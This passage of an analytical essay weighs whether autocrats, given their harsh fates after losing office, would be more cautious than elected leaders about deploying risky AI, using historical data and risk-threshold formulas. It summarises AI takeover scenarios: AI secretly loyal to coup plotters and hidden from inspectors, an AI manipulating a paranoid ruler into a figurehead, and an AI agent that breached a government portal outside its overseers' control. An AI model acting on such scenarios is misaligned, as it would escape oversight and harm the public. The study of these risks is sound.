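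This assumes that the two features have no other influence, which is open to doubt. An effective legislature might protect a former ruler directly, because his friends sit in it. Albertus and Menaldo reply that personal strength and constitutions don't always go together. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines was powerful but left no constitution in force, and went into exile, while B. J. Habibie of Indonesia was weak but left one, and came to no harm. Their assumption also passed a statistical test, but the test mainly checks whether the two features give consistent answers, and both could be misleading in the same way. Some of their estimates are also implausibly large, implying that a constitution lowers the probability of punishment by more than 100 percentage points. So the evidence that these constitutions help is fairly good, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

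### Foreign courts and the value of exile

Pinochet's constitution could not protect him outside Chile. In 1998 British authorities arrested him in London, the first time a foreign state had arrested a former leader for international human rights crimes. That year governments also agreed to create the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity.

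Until then, exile had also offered rulers safety that did not depend on their successors keeping their promises. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Krcmaric (2018) tested whether the new willingness to prosecute had changed this. He compared leaders who had presided over mass atrocities, whom he calls culpable, with those who had not. Before 1998, the two groups went into exile at almost identical rates. Since then, culpable leaders have been about six times less likely to go.

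In *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, a shorter account of the research, Krcmaric contrasts the comfortable retirements of Marcos in Hawaii and Amin in Saudi Arabia with the fate of Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who fought on until his opponents killed him in 2011. Escriba-Folch and Krcmaric (2017) report in *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?* that leaders with no record of atrocities still go into exile as often as before.

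Comparing the two groups gives stronger evidence than a before-and-after count would. If exile had become less attractive for some general reason, both groups should have avoided it. But something other than prosecution could have affected culpable leaders in particular. For example, the great powers may have had less use for brutal allies after the Cold War, and so less reason to shelter them.

The threat of prosecution also depends on where a ruler can go, and a culpable leader with a powerful protector can still find refuge. Krcmaric cited Bashar al-Assad as a ruler who clung to power because exile had become unsafe. Assad did hold on for another six years, but Russia then sheltered him.

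Krcmaric's 2015 dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma*, also found that after 1998 civil wars lasted significantly longer when a culpable leader was in power, which had not been true before, and that leaders in general became about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities. He attributes both changes to the loss of safe exile, which gives rulers who have already committed atrocities a reason to fight on and gives others a reason not to commit them. The finding about atrocities is weaker because it compares all leaders before and after 1998, and much else changed over those years.

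A record of atrocities therefore makes losing power for any reason, including an AI failure, more dangerous for a ruler considering a risky AI system. He may no longer be able to count on exile, the mildest of the usual punishments.

### Which autocrats have most to fear

The argument about AI needs to distinguish between types of autocrat, because a lone strongman is nearly twice as likely as the general secretary of a ruling party to end up in exile, in prison or dead. If personal danger makes rulers cautious about AI they can't control, personalist rulers should be the most cautious, especially those who have committed atrocities and have no foreign protector. Party leaders should behave more like presidents and prime ministers, though not exactly like them, because their 37% risk is still about five times the 7% that Debs and Goemans found for democratic leaders. That comparison is approximate,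 since the two studies cover different periods.

A ruler can also move from one group towards the other while in office. A general secretary who fills the party leadership with his own followers and takes over its decisions is safer from his colleagues for now, but he weakens the organisation that might have protected him later. His formal title would then be a worse guide to how much he has to lose than whether anyone in the party could overrule him and whether the party could govern without him.

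For the same reason, a leader's fate after an AI failure depends on the kind of trouble it causes. Suppose an AI system shuts down a country's ports for a week and the party's senior figures decide that the general secretary must take the blame. They may let him retire quietly, since they will want the same treatment when their turn comes. If the failure instead sets off an uprising that removes the whole party from power, people with no obligations to him will decide his fate.

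In all these cases, other people impose the penalties. Coup leaders punish the ruler they ousted out of fear that he will return, and new governments or foreign courts may punish him for what he did in office. An AI failure could lead to the same penalties if it gave these people an opportunity or a motive to act. Foreign courts are less likely to act, because an accident with an AI system would not normally be an international crime. However, a ruler who lost power because of such an accident could still face trial for earlier atrocities.

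Former colleagues, soldiers and foreign hosts can protect a fallen leader only while they have some power themselves. Historical rates of punishment are therefore a reasonable starting point for AI failures after which one human government replaces another, but they don't apply to failures that leave no human successor in charge.

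## Which failures of AI control would reach the ruler

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Information Age reported, in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

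The agent had acted outside the control of the people responsible for it, but no leader lost office as a result, and the government then planned tougher rules for AI. The harm was small, though, and Australians had little reason to blame their prime minister for a foreign company's software. A dictator might have kept the same incident out of the newspapers, and he would probably have survived it just as easily.

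To threaten a ruler personally, a failure has to do far more damage than that, or hit something that keeps him in power. Suppose that the dictator and the president have both accepted the AI system their engineers offered them, and that it later goes wrong in one of five ways:

| What happens | What the dictator loses | What the president loses | Do past leaders' fates apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security AI fails and people overthrow the ruler | Office, and often his country, liberty or life | Usually office at most | Yes |
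| A rival secretly commands the AI | Office, and often his country, liberty or life | Much the same, if the rival stages a coup | Yes, roughly |
| AI governs and the leader is a figurehead | Power he might have held for life | Power she would soon have given up | No |
| AI disables the state and nobody governs | Office and protection, perhaps his life | Office and protection, perhaps her life | No |
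| Everyone dies | His life | Her life | No |

The answers in the last column depend on whether a human successor remains.

### A security system that fails

In SpotMedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview about his 2024 book *Nexus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari says that Romania's secret police, the Securitate, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 civilian informers at its height and still could not keep track of everyone. He fears that a future dictator like Ceaușescu would not need so many spies, because AI could watch people through their phones, street cameras and drones, and punish any dissent.

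A ruler who replaced his informers with such a system could be overthrown the same day if it lost track of protesters marching on the palace or sent the riot police to the wrong side of the city. Whoever took over would then decide what happened to him. In Escribà-Folch's count, about two-thirds of the dictators whom citizens forced out suffered exile, prison or death.

The president doesn't need a surveillance system to stay in office. If a police AI broke down during a riot, she might lose the next election, but leaders who lose elections usually leave office unharmed. The same malfunction could get the dictator killed, so this failure fits the argument best of the five.

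A dictator would be in just as much trouble if his AI crashed at the wrong moment as if it escaped his control. His fear would therefore apply to any AI that might perform badly at such a moment, including systems far too simple to escape. He would also have to compare the AI with the people it replaced. Ceaușescu relied on human soldiers, and the army changed sides in December 1989. If the AI fails less often than officers do, the dictator is safer with it, and having so much to lose becomes a reason to adopt it.

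### An AI that secretly answers to someone else

An AI that works perfectly may be more dangerous to the dictator if it secretly serves someone else. The Forethought report *AI-enabled coups* uses the term "secret loyalty" for an AI that appears to serve the institution using it while advancing another person's interests. According to the report, executives at a leading AI project are the most likely to arrange this, but a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary could also do so.

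The head of an AI project could replace his engineers with AI systems that obey only him, then order those systems to make their successors secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass this loyalty to the next, until some of the systems were running the army's drones and communications. Inspectors might miss this because their own AI was weaker than the project's, or because they had too little access to the training data.

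In one of the report's scenarios, the head of an American government AI project builds this hidden loyalty into the military's drones, tanks and networks. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, the project head orders combat robots to surround the White House. He wouldn't need to control every weapon in the country, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. A plotter with much better hacking tools than anyone else could also seize military systems that had no hidden loyalty.

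When the report appeared in April 2025, researchers could already train AI systems to deceive users, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. The training also took so much technical work that it would have been very difficult to hide inside a prominent AI company. According to the report, this work will probably become much easier to hide once AI systems do most AI research. Detection methods should improve too, but it is less clear whether they will keep up.

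A coup of this kind would put another person in power, so the historical rates of punishment are relevant, including the 80% rate after irregular exits. A coup leader with a robot army might fear a comeback less, since the old ruler couldn't win over robots as he might his former regiments. But fewer people could restrain the new ruler. *AI-enabled coups* warns that he could replace even his closest allies with AI systems, and that atrocities might follow. The historical rates could therefore be too high or too low for such a coup.

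The president would also be in danger. The report's analysis applies to both democracies and autocracies, and a coup would take away her main protection, the expectation of leaving through an election. Her risk of punishment would rise from about 7% to much closer to 80%. The dictator's risk would also be near 80%, but his prospects after losing power were already poor. An AI-enabled coup could therefore hurt her more than him, unless he would otherwise have ruled until he died. He still has more reason to expect a plot, because coups are more common in autocracies.

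The dictator might respond by insisting on AI that is openly loyal to him alone, which he would probably want anyway. But he would need engineers to build it and other engineers to check their work, and either group could secretly give it a different loyalty. If the plotters' own AI systems only appeared to share their aims, the report suggests, the coup might succeed for a while, until the systems seized power for themselves.

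### The ruler as a figurehead

Harari thinks an AI could take over a dictatorship without a coup by becoming the adviser the ruler depends on. He calls fear the most effective tool of every dictator in history. Stalin could send an official to the Gulag or kill his family, but neither threat would work on an AI that departed from the party line or began to take power. "How do you terrorize an AI?" Harari asks in GZERO Media's 2024 interview *Why the world isn't fair*.

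The people a dictator terrorises are also the most likely to bring him down. In another interview, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari observes that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, but generals, provincial governors, wives and cousins killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. He argues that a dictator who adopts advanced AI takes on a subordinate far more powerful than himself, which he has no chance of controlling.

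Modern dictators have also lost power to subordinates more often than to citizens. In Escribà-Folch's data for 1946 to 2000, military coups and seizures of power by members of the elite removed 167 dictators, while citizens forced out 46. Popular uprisings are still common enough that a modern ruler can't ignore them, though a ruler in Rome perhaps could.

When one person holds all the power, Harari says, whoever controls that person controls the empire. Sultans and Chinese emperors had concubines, eunuchs and counsellors who knew how to play on their suspicions, and he expects an AI to find a paranoid modern autocrat just as easy to manipulate. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large companies, he told SpotMedia. In a dictatorship it would need to manipulate only "a single paranoid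 individual", so he considers dictatorships far more vulnerable.

Harari has also said that a takeover of this kind is much more likely than a robot rebellion, and that the only thing still missing is enough trust in the algorithm among the people at the top. The ruler would still sign decrees and appear on television, but the AI would choose what information reached him and, in effect, what he decided.

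Fear is only one way to control a subordinate. Engineers can copy an AI system, test it thousands of times and retrain it, which nobody can do with a general. It is uncertain how well those methods would work on a system more capable than the engineers. The president can't terrorise an AI either, but she doesn't govern by terror, so she loses less if terror stops working.

In Harari's scenario, an AI system with no ambition could still end up making the decisions if the ruler had no other way of finding out what was going on in his own country. The comparison with Roman generals is also imperfect because it suggests that AI systems would want power for themselves, as the generals did.

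Archigos excludes figureheads, so it is hard to measure what an autocrat would lose by becoming one. He might keep his palace, income and bodyguards. If he values power for its own sake, he would lose far more than the president, because he might have expected to rule for another twenty years, compared with her three. If he never noticed that he had lost power, he might not feel any loss.

His comfort would last only while his signature was useful to the AI and other people had not realised that he was no longer in charge. If his generals then removed him, he would face the usual dangers of a coup.

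Harari's argument is more about how likely a takeover is than about how badly it would hurt the ruler. Either could give a dictator reason to be careful. Harari doesn't assume that dictators will be careful, and he urges them not to rush to embrace AI. He calls them "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield", according to SuperSummary's study guide to his book *Nexus*.

### Trusting the AI or trusting subordinates

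Pedro Doria's wiki page *Nexus, by Yuval Noah Harari* summarises a thought experiment from the book in which a security algorithm wakes a dictator to warn him that his defence minister is about to stage a coup. If he ignores the warning and it is right, he may be dead by morning. If he acts on it, he has let the algorithm decide who lives and who dies in his government. He has no good way to tell whether the algorithm is right, mistaken, or trying to remove the one minister who could have stopped it.

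The autocrat could set up a body of experts to check the algorithm. They would need technical knowledge, independence and the authority to overrule it, and a body with those powers could also constrain him. So he can trust the algorithm and risk being controlled by it, or build an institution strong enough to supervise it and accept limits on his own power. The president has less to fear from such a body because she already works under courts and auditors she doesn't control.

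SuperSummary gives another reason why Harari expects dictators to choose badly. Totalitarian regimes teach that their leaders are infallible, and they may come to believe the same of AI. They also tend to lack institutions that catch mistakes, so an error by the AI could do enormous damage before anyone corrected it.

The dilemma is older than AI, however. A dictator whose human spy chief accused the defence minister would face the same choice, and the spy chief might have his own motives. Many rulers have coped by keeping several security agencies that spy on each other. A dictator could similarly buy AI systems from different developers and compare their warnings. *AI-enabled coups* recommends that governments obtain military AI from several providers, though to prevent coups in general rather than to keep dictators in office.

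The dictator could probably reduce the danger by using rival systems, but he couldn't remove it. Rival systems would help if one had a secret loyalty or an unusual fault. They would help much less if they all descended from the same few compromised systems, or had the same faults because they were trained similarly. When they disagreed, he would again need human experts to tell him which one to believe.

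A ruler who refused to use AI would still be in danger from subordinates such as the defence minister. Subordinates have overthrown hundreds of rulers, which no AI has yet done. A dictator who has already survived two plots may therefore fear his subordinates more than AI.

### Collective leadership and powerful presidents

Harari's picture of a single paranoid ruler fits personalist regimes much better than ruling parties with a functioning collective leadership, where several senior figures share the big decisions and compete with one another. These figures can remove their leader, as Khrushchev's fall showed, and they might do so if he started repeating whatever his AI told him. The AI would have to deceive most of them, and some would gain by exposing the deception.

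That protection could disappear if the members of a collective leadership all took their briefings from the same system. A false report can fool ten people almost as easily as one person, and a general secretary who controls the system can decide what the other nine see. A collective leadership is harder to capture only if its members have separate sources of information and can still outvote the leader.

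Personalist rulers are the easiest for an AI to capture, by Harari's argument, and historically they have also fared worst after losing power. On both counts, they therefore have the most reason to worry about AI they can't control, while the head of a collective leadership has considerably less.

Elected leaders also differ from one another. *AI-enabled coups* imagines a popular president who deploys AI throughout the executive branch and requires it to prioritize presidential directives, with only minimal checks on whether an order is legal. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts allow the deployment. The AI systems replace civil servants who might have refused an unlawful order. The report considers such refusals one of the most important limits on power in history.

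An AI that manipulated that president could steer most of the government through one person, as Harari fears it would in a dictatorship. Congress could still pass laws, but it would have trouble getting anyone to carry them out. An American president can already order a nuclear strike without asking Congress, so an AI that deceived her during a crisis might not need to deceive many other people.

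Unlike the dictator, she would still have a fixed term. When it ended, the AI would have to manipulate her successor as well, or help her stay in office illegally. Keeping her there would require the cooperation of many more people, unless machines had replaced them too. Elections therefore offer some protection even where a president has gathered great power. But how easily an AI could capture a government depends heavily on how many people could notice the manipulation and refuse to go along with it, and some elected governments may have fewer such people than some party dictatorships.

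### Failures that leave no human successor

If AI systems spread through a country's networks and shut down its banks, telephones and military command, and no person or group took control, the country's leader, whether a dictator or a president, would still have the title but could not govern. The leader also could not be tried by a court or exiled by a junta.

Hungry crowds, local militias or their own unpaid guards could still attack either leader. The dictator would probably be in more danger, since he has made more enemies and depends more on armed protection, whereas the president might be able to go home to neighbours who bear her no grudge. This is a guess, because the historical data describe leaders whom other people replaced.

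State collapses such as Somalia's in 1991 are the nearest precedent, but not a very close one. President Siad Barre's enemies were human rebels who meant to take his place, and they drove him from the capital before the central government disappeared. He also escaped abroad, which a ruler could do after an AI disaster only if another country still had a working government and would let him in.

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill dictators and democratic leaders alike, so the recorded gap in their fates after office would give dictators no extra reason for caution. Democratic leaders might even have slightly more to lose, since they could otherwise expect a safe retirement, while dictators might have died in a coup anyway. Harari told SpotMedia that a single computer deciding to kill all humans and take over the world was "extremely unlikely". Experts disagree about the risk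 of extinction.

The historical record is therefore least informative about the worst catastrophe, human extinction. It gives a dictator special reason to fear failures that would let other people overthrow him, and the rest of humanity would survive most of those. To guard against them, he would pay for AI that was reliable and loyal to him, and would look hard for any sign of a rival's influence. He might still miss a system that had no human master and pursued its own aims. But keeping AI away from his weapons and communications altogether would also reduce the danger of extinction, even if he did it only to stop his generals from overthrowing him.

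## How much risk a self-interested leader would accept

A leader who cares only about his own fate can treat a risky AI system as a bet. If the system works, it may help him stay in power, but if it escapes control, it may ruin him. His risk threshold is the highest probability of losing control of the system at which he would still deploy it. A short formula gives this threshold, and the results offer weaker support for the idea that dictators would be cautious than one might expect from the figures on exile and execution.

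### Deriving the threshold

The formula covers a single year and uses six quantities:

- I is the value to the leader of holding office.
- O is the average value to him of losing office in the ordinary ways, from retirement to a coup.
- L is the value to him of whatever follows a loss of control.
- h is his chance of ouster during the year without the AI.
- h′ is his chance of ouster with the AI, provided it stays under control.
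- p is the chance that the AI escapes control.

The letters I and O follow Debs and Goemans. If the leader refuses the AI, he keeps office with probability 1 − h and loses it with probability h. On average, refusing is worth

(1 − h)I + hO

If he deploys the AI and it stays under control, only his chance of ouster changes, so the result is worth

(1 − h′)I + h′O

The second amount exceeds the first by (h − h′)(I − O), which is his gain from an AI that works. This gain is the reduction in his chance of ouster multiplied by how much worse off an ouster would leave him.

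If the AI escapes control, he ends up with L instead, so he loses (1 − h′)I + h′O − L compared with an AI that works. He breaks even when the probability of that loss, multiplied by its size, equals the gain. Dividing the gain by the loss gives the threshold:

p* = (h − h′)(I − O) / [(1 − h′)I + h′O − L]

A self-interested dictator should refuse an AI that would make his ouster more likely, even if his engineers could guarantee control of it. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) model rulers who block new technology because innovation often erodes the advantages that keep them in power. In their model, elites are unlikely to block it when they face strong political competition or when their position is very secure. A dictator might therefore reject AI that would enrich independent businessmen, even if he had no fear of the AI itself.

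But AI could also help him stay in power, most obviously through surveillance. It could also speed up economic growth, and Treisman (2014), in *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover*, found that faster growth improves a ruler's short-run chances of staying in office in both dictatorships and democracies.

### A worked example

Suppose a leader values holding office at 100, a safe retirement at 60, and exile, prison or death at 0. These values are invented, but the odds of escaping punishment come from historical data. In the year after losing office, 59% of autocrats and 93% of democratic leaders escaped punishment. The value of an ordinary loss of office, O, is therefore 0.59 × 60 = 35.4 for an autocrat and 0.93 × 60 = 55.8 for a democratic leader.

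Suppose the AI would cut the dictator's yearly chance of ouster from 10% to 5%, and the president's from 25% to 20%. The size of these cuts is a guess, but the starting rates are realistic. Geddes and colleagues calculated that, excluding natural deaths and foreign invasions, about 5% of monarchs lost power each year, as did 16% to 20% of military rulers, depending on the dataset. The true rates are somewhat higher, because the calculation covers only leaders who were in power on 1 January and so misses anyone who took and lost power within the same year. Dictators stayed in power for about seven years on average, which is roughly what a constant 14% yearly chance of losing power would produce.

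Elected leaders leave office sooner. *The Half-life of Leaders and the Half-life of Regimes* (2012), a blog post that combines Archigos with a dataset on political systems, finds that half of the leaders in systems with competitive elections are gone after about two years, compared with about 12 years for absolute monarchs. If leaders left at a constant rate, 29% of elected leaders and 6% of monarchs would leave each year. The post advises caution about these estimates. They also include every kind of departure, even those required by term limits, which an AI could not lawfully help a president escape.

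If a loss of control leads to the leader's removal, the dictator would probably fall to a coup or revolt. Only about a fifth of leaders removed that way escape punishment, so his L is 0.2 × 60 = 12. The president would probably lose the next election, so her L is 55.8, the same as her O. If the loss of control kills them, L is 0 for both.

In the removal case, the dictator gains 0.05 × 64.6 = 3.23 from an AI that works. His position with a working AI is worth 96.77, so losing control costs him 96.77 − 12 = 84.77. Dividing 3.23 by 84.77 gives a threshold of about 3.8%. The same steps give the other figures:

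| Leader | Yearly chance of ouster without and with AI | Threshold if failure means removal | Threshold if failure means death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 10% and 5% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| President | 25% and 20% | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Dictator in greater danger | 20% and 5% | 11.4% | 10.0% |

The dictator accepts less risk than the president if failure means removal, as the argument predicts, but more if failure means death. If the AI turns a ruler as insecure as a typical general into one as secure as a typical king, he accepts far more risk than she does in either case.

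### Why a harsh fate has two opposite effects

A harsh fate after office makes an AI failure worse for a ruler, but it also makes anything that keeps the ruler in power more valuable. When ousters are rare, the highest risk of AI failure a ruler would accept is roughly the reduction in the chance of ouster, multiplied by the loss from an ordinary ouster and divided by the loss from an AI failure. Cruel treatment of fallen rulers increases both losses.

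If an AI failure led to the same range of fates as any other loss of office, so that L equalled O, the two effects would cancel. The threshold would become (h − h′) / (1 − h′), which does not depend on what happens to fallen leaders. For a dictator whose chance of ouster drops from 10% to 5%, it would be about 5.3%. So the 41% rate of punishment among fallen autocrats does not by itself make a dictator cautious. In the example, he is cautious because an AI failure would remove him in a worse way than usual, through an irregular exit, after which 80% of autocrats are punished.

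Death is more than twice as bad as an ordinary ouster for the president, who can expect a safe retirement, but only about one and a half times as bad for the dictator. The higher turnover of elected leaders does not explain this result. If the AI also cut the president's chance of ouster from 10% to 5%, her thresholds would be 5.3% for removal and 2.3% for death, still on either side of the dictator's.

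Many leaders would think that some failures would remove them from power and others would kill them. With the values in the example, the dictator and the president have the same threshold, about 3.6%, if each believes that 48% of failures would be fatal. The dictator is more cautious if both believe the share is lower, and the president is more cautious if both believe it is higher. The comparison therefore depends partly on which of the five failures described earlier a leader has in mind.

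If the risk were a coup by someone who secretly commands the AI, the president would be more cautious than the dictator. If her L falls to 12, the same as his, her threshold drops to about 2.8%, compared with his 3.8%.

Under the formula, an autocrat who is more likely to be punished after losing office may accept more risk, because he gains more from staying in power. A lone strongman has a 69% chance of punishment, and a party leader has a 37% chance. With the same reduction from 10% to 5% and an L of 12 for both, the strongman's threshold is about 4.9% and the party leader's about 3.7%. The strongman is more cautious only if the party leader would be treated more leniently after an AI failure. For example, if the party let its leader retire on the usual terms after the failure, the leader's threshold would rise to about 5.3%.

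### How much security the AI would provide

The benefit to the dictator may be larger than the example assumes, because surveillance would mainly help him prevent coups and revolts rather than avoid a planned retirement. If every ouster that the AI prevented would have been irregular, the gain would rise from 3.23 to 4.4, and his threshold in the removal case would be about 5.1%.

A large enough gain in security outweighs an autocrat's fear of a bad end. Suppose the AI leaves him with a 5% yearly chance of ouster, whatever his starting risk. If that were a cut of more than about eight percentage points, he would accept more risk than the president does for her five-point cut, even in the removal case. A military ruler who starts at 16% to 20% would get a cut of 11 to 15 points, while a monarch already at 5% would get none. The argument therefore fits secure autocrats much better than those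 who expect a coup, although the insecure ones are usually in more danger.

Published estimates give some idea of whether a leader would face risks near these thresholds. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume a 15% risk of catastrophe if a state races to build superintelligence with standard safety precautions. They base this on surveys in which 38% to 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. They put the typical median forecast for human extinction at about 5%. A leader who believed the 15% figure would refuse in every case in the table. But that figure covers the whole transition to superintelligence, while the thresholds cover a year's use of one system, and an AI that only watched street cameras might be much safer.

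### Different values for exile and retirement

Giving exile a value of zero is harsh, since many exiled leaders eventually go home. Some leaders might also enjoy retirement, while others can hardly bear it. Changing these values, with the same chances of ouster as before (10% and 5% for the dictator, 25% and 20% for the president), gives these thresholds:

| Value of retirement and exile | Dictator, removal | President, removal | Dictator, death | President, death |
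|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement 60, exile 0 | 3.8% | 6.3% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Retirement 60, exile 30 | 4.0% | 6.3% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Retirement 60, exile 60 | 4.2% | 6.3% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Retirement 20, exile 0 | 4.8% | 6.3% | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| Retirement 90, exile 0 | 2.9% | 6.3% | 2.4% | 0.8% |

The value of exile makes surprisingly little difference. If exile were as pleasant as retirement, an ordinary ouster would be less bad for the leader, but so would an AI failure that led to removal. The president's threshold for removal never changes, because her L equals her O.

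The value of retirement matters much more when failure means death. A president who would be nearly as happy out of office as in it gains little from an AI that helps her stay, so she has little reason to risk her life for it. But if retirement is worth less than about 28, the president accepts slightly more risk of death than the dictator instead of less, because she dreads leaving office and will probably have to leave sooner than he will.

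### Gains that last and other benefits

A one-year calculation is suitable if the AI could escape in any year of its use. But if the main danger comes when the leader first switches it on, he takes the risk once and may benefit for decades.

CORE Econ's *Leibniz 22.2.1*, part of an economics textbook, models a dictator whose yearly chance of dismissal stays the same however long he has ruled. His expected time in office is one divided by that chance, so he can expect ten years at 10% a year and twenty at 5%. If he cared only about his years in office, he would accept a one-time risk of up to 50% of losing office immediately in order to double his expected time there.

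Old age would reduce this. A dictator who could rule for at most another fifteen years would accept a risk of about 26%. A president with at most four years left, whose yearly chance of ouster fell from 25% to 20%, would accept only about 7%. These figures leave out what happens after the leaders lose power. But the one-year formula leaves out the fact that a dictator, who has no term limit, can keep the benefits of a successful gamble for much longer. This advantage could easily outweigh the difference between 3.8% and 6.3%.

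A leader may also do better by waiting until the AI is safer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the dangers of waiting against the danger of deploying too early. It assumes that a successful deployment ends the other dangers and that engineers make the system steadily safer. If the deployment risk falls by 10% a year and humanity faces a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes, it should wait until the deployment risk is down to about 1%. According to the essay, most actors care more about their own survival, which is in greater danger, and will therefore deploy sooner. By the same arithmetic, an actor with a 1% yearly chance of losing everything would accept a deployment risk of about 9%, and one with a 10% chance would accept 50%.

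According to the essay, publishing a technique that makes AI safer could increase the danger to humanity if it lowers the risk below a selfish leader's threshold but not below the threshold that is best for everyone else. For example, a dictator who had refused an AI with a 12% risk might accept it once a new technique lowered the risk to 8%.

The formula also assumes that AI affects only how long a leader keeps office, not how much office is worth to him. But advanced AI might bring him wealth, military victories or medical treatments that extend his life. If a working AI made office worth 110 instead of 100, the dictator's thresholds would rise to about 13.5% for removal and 12% for death, and the president's to about 23.5% and 10.3%. This modest improvement affects the dictator's thresholds more than the harshness of his fate does.

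In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) likens superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Considering only the interests of people alive now, he finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. The comparison might persuade an ailing eighty-year-old leader, whether a dictator or a president.

### Rivals abroad

Refusing AI may raise a leader's chance of ouster, because a foreign enemy could use its own AI to help overthrow him. If refusing would raise the dictator's chance of ouster from 10% to 15%, and deploying AI would still lower it to 5%, his threshold in the removal case would double to about 7.6%.

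Rivalry can make leaders accept even more risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two competitors developing AGI and identifies a "suicide region", in which a competitor deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Each compares being first with being second, and because a catastrophe would hurt both of them whoever caused it, that harm doesn't affect the choice. This reasoning applies to an AI that could kill everyone, but not to a dictator's own surveillance system, whose failure would help his opponents at home and leave foreign leaders unharmed.

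Roussel and colleagues model two states in a similar race and find that both may prefer to pause if they consider losing control bad enough. In their model, the harm from losing control can be many times greater than the benefit of winning, since a state might weigh the collapse of civilisation against a strategic advantage. A leader who thinks only of himself has much less to lose, because the worst outcome for him is his own death, and a coup may already threaten his life.

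### What else a leader might care about

The formula treats a leader as indifferent to risk itself, so that an even chance of 100 or 0 is as good to him as a certain 50. A ruler who especially dreads ruin would give more weight to an AI disaster, but also to the coup that the AI might prevent, so his dread could raise or lower the threshold. Some of Bostrom's models allow for a similar reluctance to gamble, because they give extra years of good life less value the more years a person already has.

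Concern for his family would also give a ruler more reason both to fear an AI he cannot control and to want its protection. According to Treisman, most autocrats want to stay in power and to pass the state on to a son or a trusted aide. An AI that took over the government would end the dynasty, but so might a revolution, and either could endanger the ruler's children.

Ideology could make a ruler more cautious. A general secretary who believed above all in his party might not mind much if a younger colleague replaced him, because the party would continue. If an AI displaced the whole party, he would lose everything he had worked for. For both reasons, he would accept less risk from AI. But if he thought the party needed AI to survive, he might take a risk that a more selfish ruler would refuse.

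Concern for other people would also lower the threshold when failure means extinction. If each leader considered everyone's death to be as much worse than their own death as holding office is better than it, L would be −100. This would roughly halve both thresholds, from 3.3% to about 1.6% for the dictator and from 2.4% to about 1.2% for the president. The dictator would still accept more risk than the president.

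## Whether personal danger makes leaders cautious or reckless

Leaders who could lose their lives along with their office have sometimes avoided risks and sometimes taken enormous ones. Research on their behaviour, most of it about war, suggests that a leader who already expects violent removal may gamble to prevent it, while one who is safe for now but would lose office after a failure tends to be careful. Many autocrats have been in both positions at different times.

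### Gambling for resurrection

Suppose a president has sent troops into a foreign civil war and the campaign is failing. If she brings them home, she will probably lose the next election. If she sends more troops and they succeed, she may keep her job. If they fail too, she will lose the election, but she probably would have lost it anyway. Sending more troops could therefore be a good bet for her even if it is a terrible one for her country.

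*Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) analyses foreign interventions as a principal-agent problem, in which voters (the principal) rely on a head of state (the agent) who knows more than they do. In the model, voters can't see how promising a war is or whether their leader is adventurous or timid. Voters' attempts to guard against bad decisions give some leaders a reason to take risks.

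The argument that danger makes leaders reckless depends on truncated punishment, a limit on how much a leader can suffer. Once he expects to reach that limit, further failure adds little to his punishment. But if a dictator's officers would shoot him only after a failed war, he has a strong reason to avoid war. So a harsh penalty encourages gambling only when the leader expects to suffer it anyway.

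Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that a leader may gamble even if everybody knows the odds and he has no particular taste for risk. In their model he needs the support of more than half of a group of n people, who might be generals, party officials or voters. Each of them supports him with probability s, which is higher when the war goes better. His chance of keeping office is approximately

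Φ[√n(s − ½)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When the war is going badly, a small improvement hardly helps him. Near the middle of the curve it helps him a great deal, and once he is safe it hardly matters again.

With a group of 200, a leader whose s is 0.4 has about an 8% chance of staying in office. Suppose a risky offensive would move s to either 0.3 or 0.5, with equal probability. His average s would still be 0.4, but his chance of staying would rise to about 25%, because failure can lower it by at most 8 points while success raises it to 50%. A leader who starts at 0.6 has a 92% chance of staying, and a gamble of the same size, which would move s to 0.5 or 0.7, would cut that to about 75%. The same leader should therefore attack if his s is 0.4 but not if it is 0.6.

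Goemans and Fey assume that leaders care only about keeping office, so their model treats retirement and execution the same. A leader's willingness to take risks in the model depends on how close he is to losing power, not on what would happen to him afterward. A president far behind in the polls would therefore gamble for the same reason as a dictator whose army is deserting him.

### Germany and Russia in the First World War

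The severity of the punishment matters more in Goemans's earlier explanation of why some leaders keep fighting wars they are losing. *Fighting for Survival* (Goemans 2000) compared democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes, which combine features of both. Only leaders of mixed regimes were likely to lose power and also suffer exile, prison or death whether their defeat was moderate or disastrous. Such a leader gains little for himself by settling on moderately bad terms, so he has reason to keep fighting in the hope of winning. Wars that a mixed regime was losing lasted longer than other wars and killed more soldiers on both sides.

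Imperial Germany had elections and a parliament, but the Kaiser could dismiss the chancellor at will. According to Goemans, both German and Russian leaders recognised that they were losing the First World War and fought on because of what they expected to happen to them afterwards. He argues that their chance of losing office could not explain the decision by itself.

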